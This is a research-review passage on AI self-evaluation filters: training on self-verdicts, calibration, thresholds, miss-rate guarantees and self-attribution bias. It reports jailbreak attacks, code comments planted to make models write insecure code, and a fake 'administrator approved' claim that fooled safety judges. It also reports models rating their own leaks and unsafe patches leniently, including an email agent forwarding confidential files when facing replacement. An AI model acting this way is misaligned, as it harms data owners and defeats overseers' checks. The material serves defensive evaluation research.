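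The researchers didn't test SAGE on harmless requests that look dangerous, so its over-refusal rate is unknown. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, SAGE lowered the three small models' accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, while Phute and colleagues' filter lowered it by 6 to 19. Few exam questions resemble harmful requests, so SAGE's small loss is weak evidence of how it handles borderline cases.

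### Training on the model's own verdict

SDGO uses the model's judgment during training, so the finished model needs no special instruction. The model first writes several answers to a prompt, which may be harmless, openly harmful or disguised by an attack. The same model then judges whether the request is harmful and whether each answer is. The two verdicts determine the reward:

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the answer | Reward |
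|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

The model also judges whether the answer is appropriate. If it calls an answer safe but inappropriate, the reward changes sign. Refusing a harmless request should therefore earn −0.5, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

Training then compares the answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a harmful request, then labels six as harmful and two as proper refusals. Each harmful answer gets a reward of −1 and each refusal gets 1, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives about 1.7 for each refusal and about −0.6 for each harmful answer. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with positive values more likely and the others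 less likely. The updated model then writes new answers. The researchers ran three rounds with 2,000 examples each.

On the 480 test prompts, attack success fell from 34% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 81% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o judged these answers, so the improvement doesn't just reflect the models' ratings of their own answers. On 300 prompts with new harmful requests or attacks absent from training, success fell from 28% to 0% for Llama and from 51% to 3% for Qwen.

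Over-refusal on XSTest rose a little, from 6% to 10% for Llama and from 2% to 6% for Qwen, or about ten more questions each. For comparison, Ding and colleagues trained both models on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those versions still failed on 4% and 6% of the 480 attacks and refused 12% and 17% of the XSTest questions.

However, if the model fails to identify a harmful request and its answer as harmful, the answer earns a reward of 0.5 and may become more likely. The good results suggest that this was uncommon on the tested attacks, where both models usually identified the request as harmful even before training.

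### Steering the answer as the model writes it

*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* describes another method, which keeps the main model's weights fixed and changes its choice of words when a signal suggests danger. The "neuron" is a small formula that adds up a signal over time. It is borrowed from descriptions of nerve cells and is separate from the language model.

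Before the answer begins, the model rates the prompt from 0 to 10 for severity (S), actionability, evasion and targeting. The system takes the two highest of the last three ratings, P₁ and P₂, and computes

risk = max(S, S/2 + (P₁ + P₂)/4)

The strength of later interventions, α, is 0.9 if the risk is above 5 and 0.1 otherwise. A prompt with a severity of 4 and other ratings of 9, 7 and 2 has a risk of 2 + 4 = 6, so its α is 0.9.

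A second, much smaller model from the same family, trained for safety, runs alongside the main one. At each token the system measures how far their predictions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds the difference to a running total that gradually leaks away. When the total crosses a threshold, the system mixes the two predictions and resets it:

new probability = main + α × (safety model − main)

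Suppose the main model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the safety model gives it 0.1. With α at 0.9 the new probability is 0.17, and with α at 0.1 it is 0.73.

The table shows results without and with the method. PAIR is an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. In the other attack, the attacker supplies the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, which is dangerous because of autoregressive consistency. The last column covers harmless requests from FalseReject.

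| Model | PAIR succeeds | Supplied opening succeeds | Harmless requests answered usefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76% → 6% | 67% → 5% | 79% → 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% → 2% | 50% → 3% | 22% → 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% → 8% | 3% → 1% | 60% → 45% |

The paper states that its method doesn't increase false rejection, but its figures show that it does. All three models became less useful on harmless requests, and the drop was largest for Qwen3, which had few failures to fix.

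Little of the safety gain comes from self-assessment. With the self-rating removed and α fixed at 0.75, Vicuna still resisted attacks about as well, with PAIR succeeding 2% to 8% of the time depending on the threshold. The second model seems to provide most of the protection, while the self-rating mainly limits interference with ordinary answers.

### When generator and evaluator fail together

A model can't reject an answer for an error it can't recognize. If it hasn't learned that two cleaning products react to form a toxic gas, it won't object to an answer that combines them, whatever the wording of the evaluation question. The same gap in knowledge causes both the error and the failure to catch it.

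The chance that a system releases a bad output is

P(bad output released) = P(bad output) × P(miss | bad output)

The second factor is how often the evaluator misses this generator's bad outputs. Suppose the generator fails 10% of the time. If the evaluator's errors are independent of the generator's and it misses 10% of bad outputs, the system releases a bad output 1% of the time. If the evaluator instead misses 60% of this generator's failures, the system releases one 6% of the time. A developer who measured the 10% miss rate on harmful texts from another source would then underestimate the rate of released bad outputs by a factor of six.

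In Zhao and colleagues' tests of ordinary self-evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B wrote harmful answers to 93% of the prompts from one attack, REDA, and flagged all of them when it evaluated its own outputs. Under another attack, DRA, it wrote harmful answers to 94% of the prompts, and 59% still had harmful answers after self-evaluation, which implies that it missed about 62% of them. Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, missed only about 7% of its own harmful answers under DRA. A model that complies more often can therefore still be better at detecting its own harmful answers, at least on some attacks.

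The table of 500 ReNeLLM prompts also shows whether a model tends to misjudge the same prompts it answers harmfully, although the models were judging the requests rather than their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B's two kinds of failure tended to occur together. It failed to recognize the harm in 44% of the prompts it answered harmfully, 24% of those it answered safely, and 33% overall. Qwen2.5-7B showed no such pattern, failing to recognize the harm in 15% of the prompts it answered harmfully and 16% overall.

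Some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge come from how the question is worded. Llama missed a third of the ReNeLLM prompts when simply asked whether they were harmful, but with SAGE's more detailed checks, only 2% of a smaller set of ReNeLLM attacks succeeded. A developer should therefore try better questions before concluding that a model can't recognize a type of harm.

### Reviewing an answer for mistakes

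Recognizing a mistake in reasoning is often harder than recognizing harm, because the evaluator may have to solve the problem again. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail at this because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui put the same error in two places. In one version it was in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. In the other it was in the user's message, and the model began a new reply. The easiest errors were as plain as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

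blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% after the same error in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge they needed to correct the error.

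Tsui traces the problem to training data. In common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the typical answers contain 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of the reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. The experiment can't separate the model's tendency to continue an unfinished reply from the effect of apparent authorship, which a later section examines.

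This seems encouraging for filters, which present the answer in a new question, but Tsui had planted these errors. Models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had really made, even when those errors were presented as someone else's. A filter might do better because it only has to notice an error, not fix it. But filters probably still miss many real errors because the model doesn't know what is wrong.

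Other work also suggests that noticing the error is a major obstacle. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its reasoning in separate steps, looks for the first wrong one and starts again from the step before. The method brought gains of 15% to 31% when combined with an accurate outside check of whether each answer was right, which an ordinary self-assessment filter doesn't have.

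Better generators may also make errors that are harder to catch. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their own errors as a stronger DeepSeek model did, and suggests that stronger models have already stopped making the easy mistakes. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but such an effect could cancel the benefit of a better generator in a filtered system. If a new generator fails 5% of the time instead of 10%, but the evaluator's miss rate rises from 30% to 60%, the system still releases bad outputs 3% of the time.

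Models trained to reason at length do better on Tsui's test, with blind spots that are small or even negative. However, Tsui scored only the final answer, which a model can get right without visibly correcting its error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on school mathematics problems. The models left the error uncorrected but still reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of such errors, and from 81.9% on a set of harder problems. An evaluator that reads the reasoning as well as the answer may therefore reject a correct answer because of an error that didn't affect it.

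## Scores, thresholds and the cost in good outputs

If an evaluator replies only "yes" or "no" and the filter blocks too many good answers, the developer can only reword the evaluator's prompt and try again. With a numerical score, the developer can move the threshold instead.

### Turning a verdict into a number

One such score is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues define as the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the score takes only one step of computation.

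P(True) was usually close to 50%, and so of little use, when the prompt contained no solved examples. Adding 20 examples brought the scores closer to the real share of right answers, though it did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Models of every size were better at sorting a smaller model's answers than a larger model's, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

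A simpler score would be the probability the model gave its answer while writing it. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, found that this worked badly when they tested Google's PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers score low whether or not they are right.

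The team then had PaLM-2 write four answers to each question and assess them in several ways. In "Sample and Select", the prompt lists the answers as lettered options, and the score comes from the probability of the letter the model picks. In "Sample and Eval", the model evaluates each answer separately, much as with P(True). The hybrid method selects an answer with "Sample and Select" and then scores it with "Sample and Eval".

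| Score | Chosen answer is right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 48% | 0.40 |
| The same, averaged over tokens | 53% | 0.50 |
| Sample and Select | 58% | 0.53 |
| Sample and Select with "none of the above" | 58% | 0.73 |
| Sample and Eval | 59% | 0.74 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 58% | 0.75 |

Sample and Select picks good answers but gives poor scores, because the model must choose one of the four options even when all are wrong. Adding "none of the above" lets it reject them all. The hybrid method takes the probability that the chosen answer is right and subtracts the probability of "none of the above". If these are 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.5.

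These methods don't work for every model. With GPT-3, none of the scores that Ren and colleagues could compute had an AUROC above 0.52.

Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing an option in exam questions with "none of the above" made their models less accurate, and that the models chose it too rarely. Ren and colleagues used the probability of "none of the above" only as a warning sign. Even if that probability is always too low, it can still be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which is enough to rank them.

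### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 90% of the answers scored 0.9 should be correct.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.6. If it is calibrated, 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If only 70 and 50 are right, the scores are too high by 0.2 and 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group, which here is 0.15.

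The scores in this example are too high, but they still rank the answers usefully, because the first group contains more correct answers. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that scores can also be well calibrated but useless for ranking. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A filter can't use such a score, because any threshold would release all the answers or none.

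Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. A developer who knows that answers scored 0.9 are right 70% of the time can simply read 0.9 as 0.7. Kadavath and colleagues made a similar correction to models that had been through training on human preferences, which made their probabilities too extreme. For a choice between two options, the correction is

new p = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

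For a two-way choice, a temperature of T = 2.5 lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.86. This correction largely fixed calibration on three sets of questions, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

A developer who sets a threshold by testing it on labeled answers therefore needs good ranking and can do without calibration. Calibration matters when the threshold comes from a calculation of costs. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the output costs pM on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)F, so blocking is cheaper when

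p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the evaluator gave a score of 0.5% to outputs that are harmful 5% of the time, the system would release all of them.

### How calibrated recent models are

Most recent tests ask the model to state its confidence as a number, because developers often can't see a commercial model's token probabilities. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and computed the Brier score, the average of

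(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81, and a right one adds 0.01. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.10. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.37. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

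Reasoning also seems to help. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Models tended to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. The models without reasoning stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases. Such round numbers limit a filter because many answers get the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

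The same confidence score can correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 102 questions about charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both reported about 98% confidence on average, but GPT was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported 89% and was right 97% of the time. A developer who changes models should therefore set the threshold again.

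Self-assessment did much worse on long programming tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software problems. A new instance of the same model then read each finished solution, explored the code and estimated the chance that the solution worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
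| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Across the three models, a filter that released every solution with an estimate of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failed solutions. Fitting a correction curve to GPT's estimates cut their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but this kind of correction can't improve how well they rank the solutions. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would be accurate on average but still nearly useless for deciding which solutions to release. The test is small, and GPT's true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.70.

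Other agents rank their work better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports overconfidence with all three methods it tested, but found the scores useful for ranking.

### Answering only when confident

A system can answer only the questions for which its confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions it answers, but should make the remaining answers more reliable.

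In an unusually hard test, reported in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. The model then tried to solve them. After the team removed unclear problems and those already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 62%, and it solved nine (10%).

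The model made these estimates before it attempted the problems, so they aren't assessments of finished answers. But they show the trade-off between coverage and error. The table shows what the results would have been if the model had attempted only problems with estimates above a given threshold.

| Minimum estimate | Problems attempted | Solved | Success rate | Solutions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
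| 50% | 87 | 9 | 10% | 0 |
| 60% | 45 | 7 | 16% | 2 |
| 70% | 26 | 6 | 23% | 3 |
| 80% | 9 | 3 | 33% | 6 |

The AUROC was 0.71, so the estimates were useful for choosing problems even though they were about six times too high. Attempting only problems with at least 80% confidence would have tripled the success rate, but two-thirds of those attempts would still have failed, and it would have missed six of the nine solutions. In a filter on finished answers, the equivalent of a missed solution is a false alarm, a correct answer that the filter rejects.

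### When harmful outputs are rare

The number of good outputs blocked for each harmful one caught depends heavily on how rare harmful outputs are. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The evaluator catches 98% of the harmful ones and raises false alarms on 9% of the others, as Llama 2 did when it judged its own answers. It blocks 98 harmful outputs and 8,991 good ones, so only about 1% of the blocked outputs are harmful.

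In general, if π is the share of outputs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Harmful outputs in 100,000 | Detection | False-alarm rate | Harmful outputs missed | Good outputs blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 9% | 2 | 8,991 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.1% | 2 | 100 | 49.5% |
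| 8,000 | 98% | 9% | 160 | 8,280 | 48.6% |
| 100 | 40% | 1% | 60 | 999 | 3.8% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% prevents almost 8,900 good outputs from being blocked, and about half of the outputs still blocked are harmful. The third row uses an estimate from *PreAct-Bench* (2026) that about 8% of real requests to language models are malicious. Harmful outputs are probably much rarer than that, because models refuse many malicious requests.

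Real evaluators show the same imbalance. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a language model graded a set of responses, most of them safe, and made 233 false alarms and 76 misses. Many of its errors involved educational text or alarming words in a harmless context.

The second row of the table is optimistic because it assumes that the developer can cut false alarms without missing more harmful outputs. Raising the threshold on the same evaluator usually means missing more of them. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to recognize unsafe text from other sources. When the model reasoned before its verdict, it caught 77% of unsafe texts with a false-alarm rate of 15%, but only 14% with a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms to 1%.

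Without reasoning, the classifier caught 40% at the same 1% limit, and the last row of the table is based on this figure. Reasoning improved overall accuracy but pushed the scores toward 0 or 1. In one case, a harmless text's score rose from 9% to 99% as a model reasoned about it. A false alarm like this has the same score as a confident correct verdict, so a stricter threshold can't remove it.

Chegini and colleagues also compared token probabilities with the confidence the model stated in words. The stated confidence did much worse under strict limits on false alarms, and on several datasets it caught nothing when the limit was 1%. Token probabilities are therefore the better choice for a developer who can see them. Combining the scores from runs with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of both.

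### A guarantee on misses

Three studies from 2026 test what happens when a judge's score controls a decision. Their judges mostly assess outputs they did not produce, so the error rates are not estimates for self-assessment. But the methods apply to any score, including one a model gives its own work.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes a way to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The system checks each action that an agent proposes, such as sending an email, and blocks it if its risk score is too high. To set the threshold, the developer collects n examples of harmful actions, has the judge score them and puts the scores in order. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the score at position

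k = (n + 1)δ, rounded down

counting from the lowest. With 99 harmful examples and a target of 10%, k is 10, so the system blocks any action that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest example. If a new harmful action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It gets through only if it lands in one of the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10%.

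The guarantee holds however bad the judge is, but it limits only the average miss rate over possible sets of examples and future actions, so a developer with an unlucky set could get a higher rate. For a task with several steps, the method divides the target by the number of steps. Keeping the chance of any harmful action below 10% over 20 steps requires a target of 0.5% per step and at least 199 harmful examples to set the threshold. With fewer examples, k rounds down to zero and the system blocks everything.

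The guarantee covers only misses, so a judge can satisfy it by blocking everything. How many useful actions are blocked depends on the judge. On a set of 60 actions with a target miss rate of 10%, a nearly random judge with an AUROC of 0.53 blocked every useful action. A judge with an AUROC of 0.92 blocked 58% of them, and one with 0.98 blocked 3%. The last two judges have similar AUROCs but very different results, so AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at a particular threshold. To meet the target without blocking many useful actions, a judge has to give high scores to nearly all the harmful actions, including those that look most innocent.

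Filtering blocked a much larger share of harmless inputs on AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, where Ray used 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. With the same 10% target, Ray's reference judge, Google's Gemma-2-9B, blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions. At a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything, because Ray needed half of the malicious examples for testing and the other half were too few to set a threshold.

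The guarantee also assumes that harmful actions in use resemble the examples, and an attacker can break this assumption. Ray added to the judges' input a short claim that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. A self-assessment filter has a similar problem if the developer sets its threshold on the wrong examples, such as text the model didn't write.

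Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a filter. In 34 tasks an attack succeeded only without the filter, but in 5 it succeeded only with the filter, because the agent took a different route after a block. A test on recorded actions can't reveal such cases.

### Accepting changes on a judge's word

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge to decide which edits to an agent's written instructions to keep. Another program repeatedly proposes these edits. Normally the system keeps an edit only if the agent then gets more answers right, but when no answer key exists, the judge has to assess the agent's answers instead. A "harmful" edit in this study is one that makes the agent less accurate.

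Before using a judge, the team checked whether it could tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Otherwise, a judge can get a good AUROC by giving low scores to hard questions, without assessing the answers. On factual questions, Claude Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.74 when the team compared only answers to the same question. A judge passed the check if it did clearly better than guessing.

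| Task | What decided | Harmful changes accepted | Good changes rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 0% | 44% | 83% |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 33% | 33% | 84% |
| Factual questions | Chance | 33% | 50% | 88% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 50% | 50% | 24% |
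| Mathematics | Chance | 25% | 25% | 35% |

The judge that passed accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected so many good ones that the agent did no better than with random decisions. The team ran each arrangement only two or three times, so the differences in final accuracy on factual questions may be due to chance. In mathematics, the judge did worse than random decisions in every run.

Chen and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of judging. Without an answer key, the judge solves the problem itself and approves any answer that matches its own. Let c be the chance that the judge's solution is right, and ρ the chance that it makes the same mistake as the agent when the agent is wrong. Then

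AUROC = (1 + c − ρ) / 2

Suppose each question has four options and the judge is right 60% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the chance ρ that it repeats the agent's mistake is 0.4/3, or about 0.13, and the AUROC is 0.73. If ρ is instead 0.6, the AUROC falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

This part of the study applies most directly to self-assessment, because a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes. One comparison fits this prediction. The team tested Claude Haiku and Sonnet as judges of factual answers from an agent running on Haiku. Haiku solved slightly more of the questions itself than Sonnet did (63% against 57%), but was worse at telling the agent's right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.63 against 0.74). A single comparison can't rule out other explanations. The study's theoretical model also doesn't apply when checking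 is much easier than solving, as when a program can be run.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

A system can run a second check only when the first score is unclear, as the paired evaluators for Gemini do. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev scored the harmfulness of each request to a small Qwen model. The system blocked requests that scored at least 0.9 and answered those below 0.3 without further checks. For scores in between, Qwen wrote an answer and Jev then judged it.

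The test used 720 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. The table compares this tiered filter with one that blocks every request above a single threshold.

| Filter | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Requests sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% | – |
| Single threshold at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | – |
| Tiered, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Single threshold at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | – |
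| Tiered, adjusted thresholds | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The original tiered filter refused fewer harmless requests than the single threshold at 0.5 but answered more harmful ones. Raising the single threshold to 0.765 did better than the original tiers and required no reviews. Adjusting the tiered thresholds too gave the tiered filter a small advantage over the single threshold, equal to about five of the 720 harmful requests.

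The review was not very accurate. Jev blocked 13 of the 79 answers it reviewed, and one of the researchers read those 13 and found 6 of them safe. The review let through some harmless requests that the single threshold at 0.5 had blocked, such as "What is suicide?", but it also blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a TV show.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari then chose thresholds on 60% of the requests and tested them on the rest. The best tiered setting used no review and performed the same as the single threshold. Both refused no more than 10% of the harmless requests used to choose them, but 14% of the new ones.

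## Why models go easy on their own work

A threshold works only if the evaluator scores live outputs the same way it scored the examples the developer used to set the threshold. In self-assessment, the model scores its own live outputs, which can change the scores. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for self-attribution bias, their term for a model's leniency toward work that appears to be its own.

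### The same work in three places

Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings in three ways:

- **Fresh context.** A user's message in a new conversation contains the work and asks for a rating, much as in Phute and colleagues' filter.
- **Later turn.** The work appears in the conversation as the model's own previous message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The user asks for the work and the rating together, and the model writes both in one reply.

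Tsui's experiment could not separate two explanations for leniency: the model is still partway through a reply, or the work appears to be its own. Asking for the rating in a later turn separates them, because the work is finished and the rating starts a new message. If the rating is still lenient, the unfinished reply can't be the whole explanation.

To test judgments of correctness, the team used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, to ensure plenty of bad fixes to catch. GPT-5 wrote a patch for each problem and rated its correctness out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated GPT-5's patches, which appeared in the conversation as Claude's own. The table gives the AUROC for telling failing patches from working ones.

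| Where GPT-5's patch appeared | GPT-5 as evaluator | Claude Sonnet 4 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 ranked a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs when it rated them in a fresh context, and in 11 of 100 when it rated each patch in the same reply that produced it.

GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. If it had raised every rating by the same amount, the AUROC would have stayed the same and a developer could have corrected for the bias by moving the threshold.

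The team also tested judgments of risk. They planted comments in the code, written to look like notes from the project's maintainers, that instructed the model to write something insecure, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so an evaluator should have rejected every one. In one setting, evaluators were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as their own work. Since none of the patches was safe, the test couldn't measure how often evaluators wrongly reject safe ones.

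The largest shifts came when models used a computer. In one scenario a model handles a company's email, learns that it is about to be replaced, and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but rated the same leak 0, which would pass any threshold, when the leak was its own action. Equally large shifts in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

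All ten models showed the bias in at least one setting, but not in every setting. The prompts were simple and the conversations short, so the size of the effect in an agent's long working session is unknown.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether models rate their own work leniently because they are told they wrote it, Khullar and colleagues showed them insecure patches in a fresh context and changed only whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. Each model's average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale. Placing the patch in the model's own turn lowered the ratings by much more than that.

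*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models rated one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality. Each selection was labelled either "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten models scored the same selections higher under the "own" label.

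The two results differ less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 on a 7-point scale is small, and there is no right answer to how original a list of story ingredients is, so a label can sway the score more easily. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 on a 10-point scale and slightly lowered scores for feasibility. An effect that small could easily fall within the half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues found. Labels probably have some influence, but much less than the structure of the conversation does. Leaving words like "your answer" out of an evaluator's prompt has no downside.

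More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias either. When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code, longer reasoning weakened the bias in only a few cases. They suggest this happened because a long stretch of reasoning makes the exchange less like one in which the model has just produced the work.

In the remaining control, models rated other models' work. For code, the gap between formats appeared mostly when a model rated its own patch. If the fresh-context prompt simply invited harsher ratings, the gap would have appeared whoever wrote the patch. The pattern suggests that models somehow recognize their own output, even when the conversation presents another model's work as theirs in exactly the same way.

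There were exceptions. On 200 ready-made computer scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings, models rated actions as less risky when the actions were presented as their own, even though they hadn't produced them. On a set of essays about ethical dilemmas, which the models also hadn't written, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essays were presented as theirs.

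### What a test on fixed examples hides

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to check its own work with a follow-up question. This takes little extra compute because the model can reuse much of its earlier processing of the conversation. The developer tests the idea by pasting a fixed set of patches from another source into the conversation as if the agent had written them. The AUROC could be 0.99 in this test (right-hand column of the table) but 0.92 in use, when the agent judges patches it actually wrote.

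The threshold goes wrong too. In an invented example, the developer tests the evaluator on 100 unsafe actions and decides to block anything with a risk score of 6 or more:

| Risk score in the test | Unsafe actions | Score in use, 2 points lower | Blocked in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 10 | Below 4 | No |
| 6 or 7 | 30 | 4 or 5 | No |
| 8 or more | 60 | 6 or more | Yes |

The test predicts a miss rate of 10%, but the real rate is 40%. Little else would alert the developer, because if the scores of safe actions hardly change, false alarms stay about as common and users have no new reason to complain. Lowering the threshold to 4 would bring the miss rate back to 10%, but it would also block every safe action that scores 4 or 5.

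The same problem undermines Ray's guarantee on miss rates. To restore it, the developer has to set the threshold using the generator's own bad outputs, scored in the conversation format used in deployment. Collecting these outputs takes a lot of work because a good generator rarely produces them, someone has to label them, and each new version of the model needs a new set.

Some researchers worry that copies of a model might deliberately cover for one another. Khullar and colleagues also point out that self-attribution bias has much the same result, since it leads models to approve their own bad actions even when they are very unlikely to be scheming. Leniency is therefore weak evidence of scheming, and a model with no hidden aims can still be a poor judge of its own work.

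### Preferring one's own output to another model's

Self-attribution bias is a change in how a model rates a piece of work when the work is presented as its own. Self-preference is a tendency to favor its own output over another model's when choosing between them or scoring both. Self-preference can appear even in a fresh context that doesn't mention authorship, so moving the evaluation to a new conversation doesn't necessarily remove it. It is also harder to measure, since a model may prefer its own answer because it is better.

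One way around this is to use criteria that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. They looked only at criteria that an output had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

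ratio = wrong passes for the judge's own outputs / wrong passes for unrelated models' outputs

Both terms are rates. If a judge wrongly passes 3% of its own failures and 2% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

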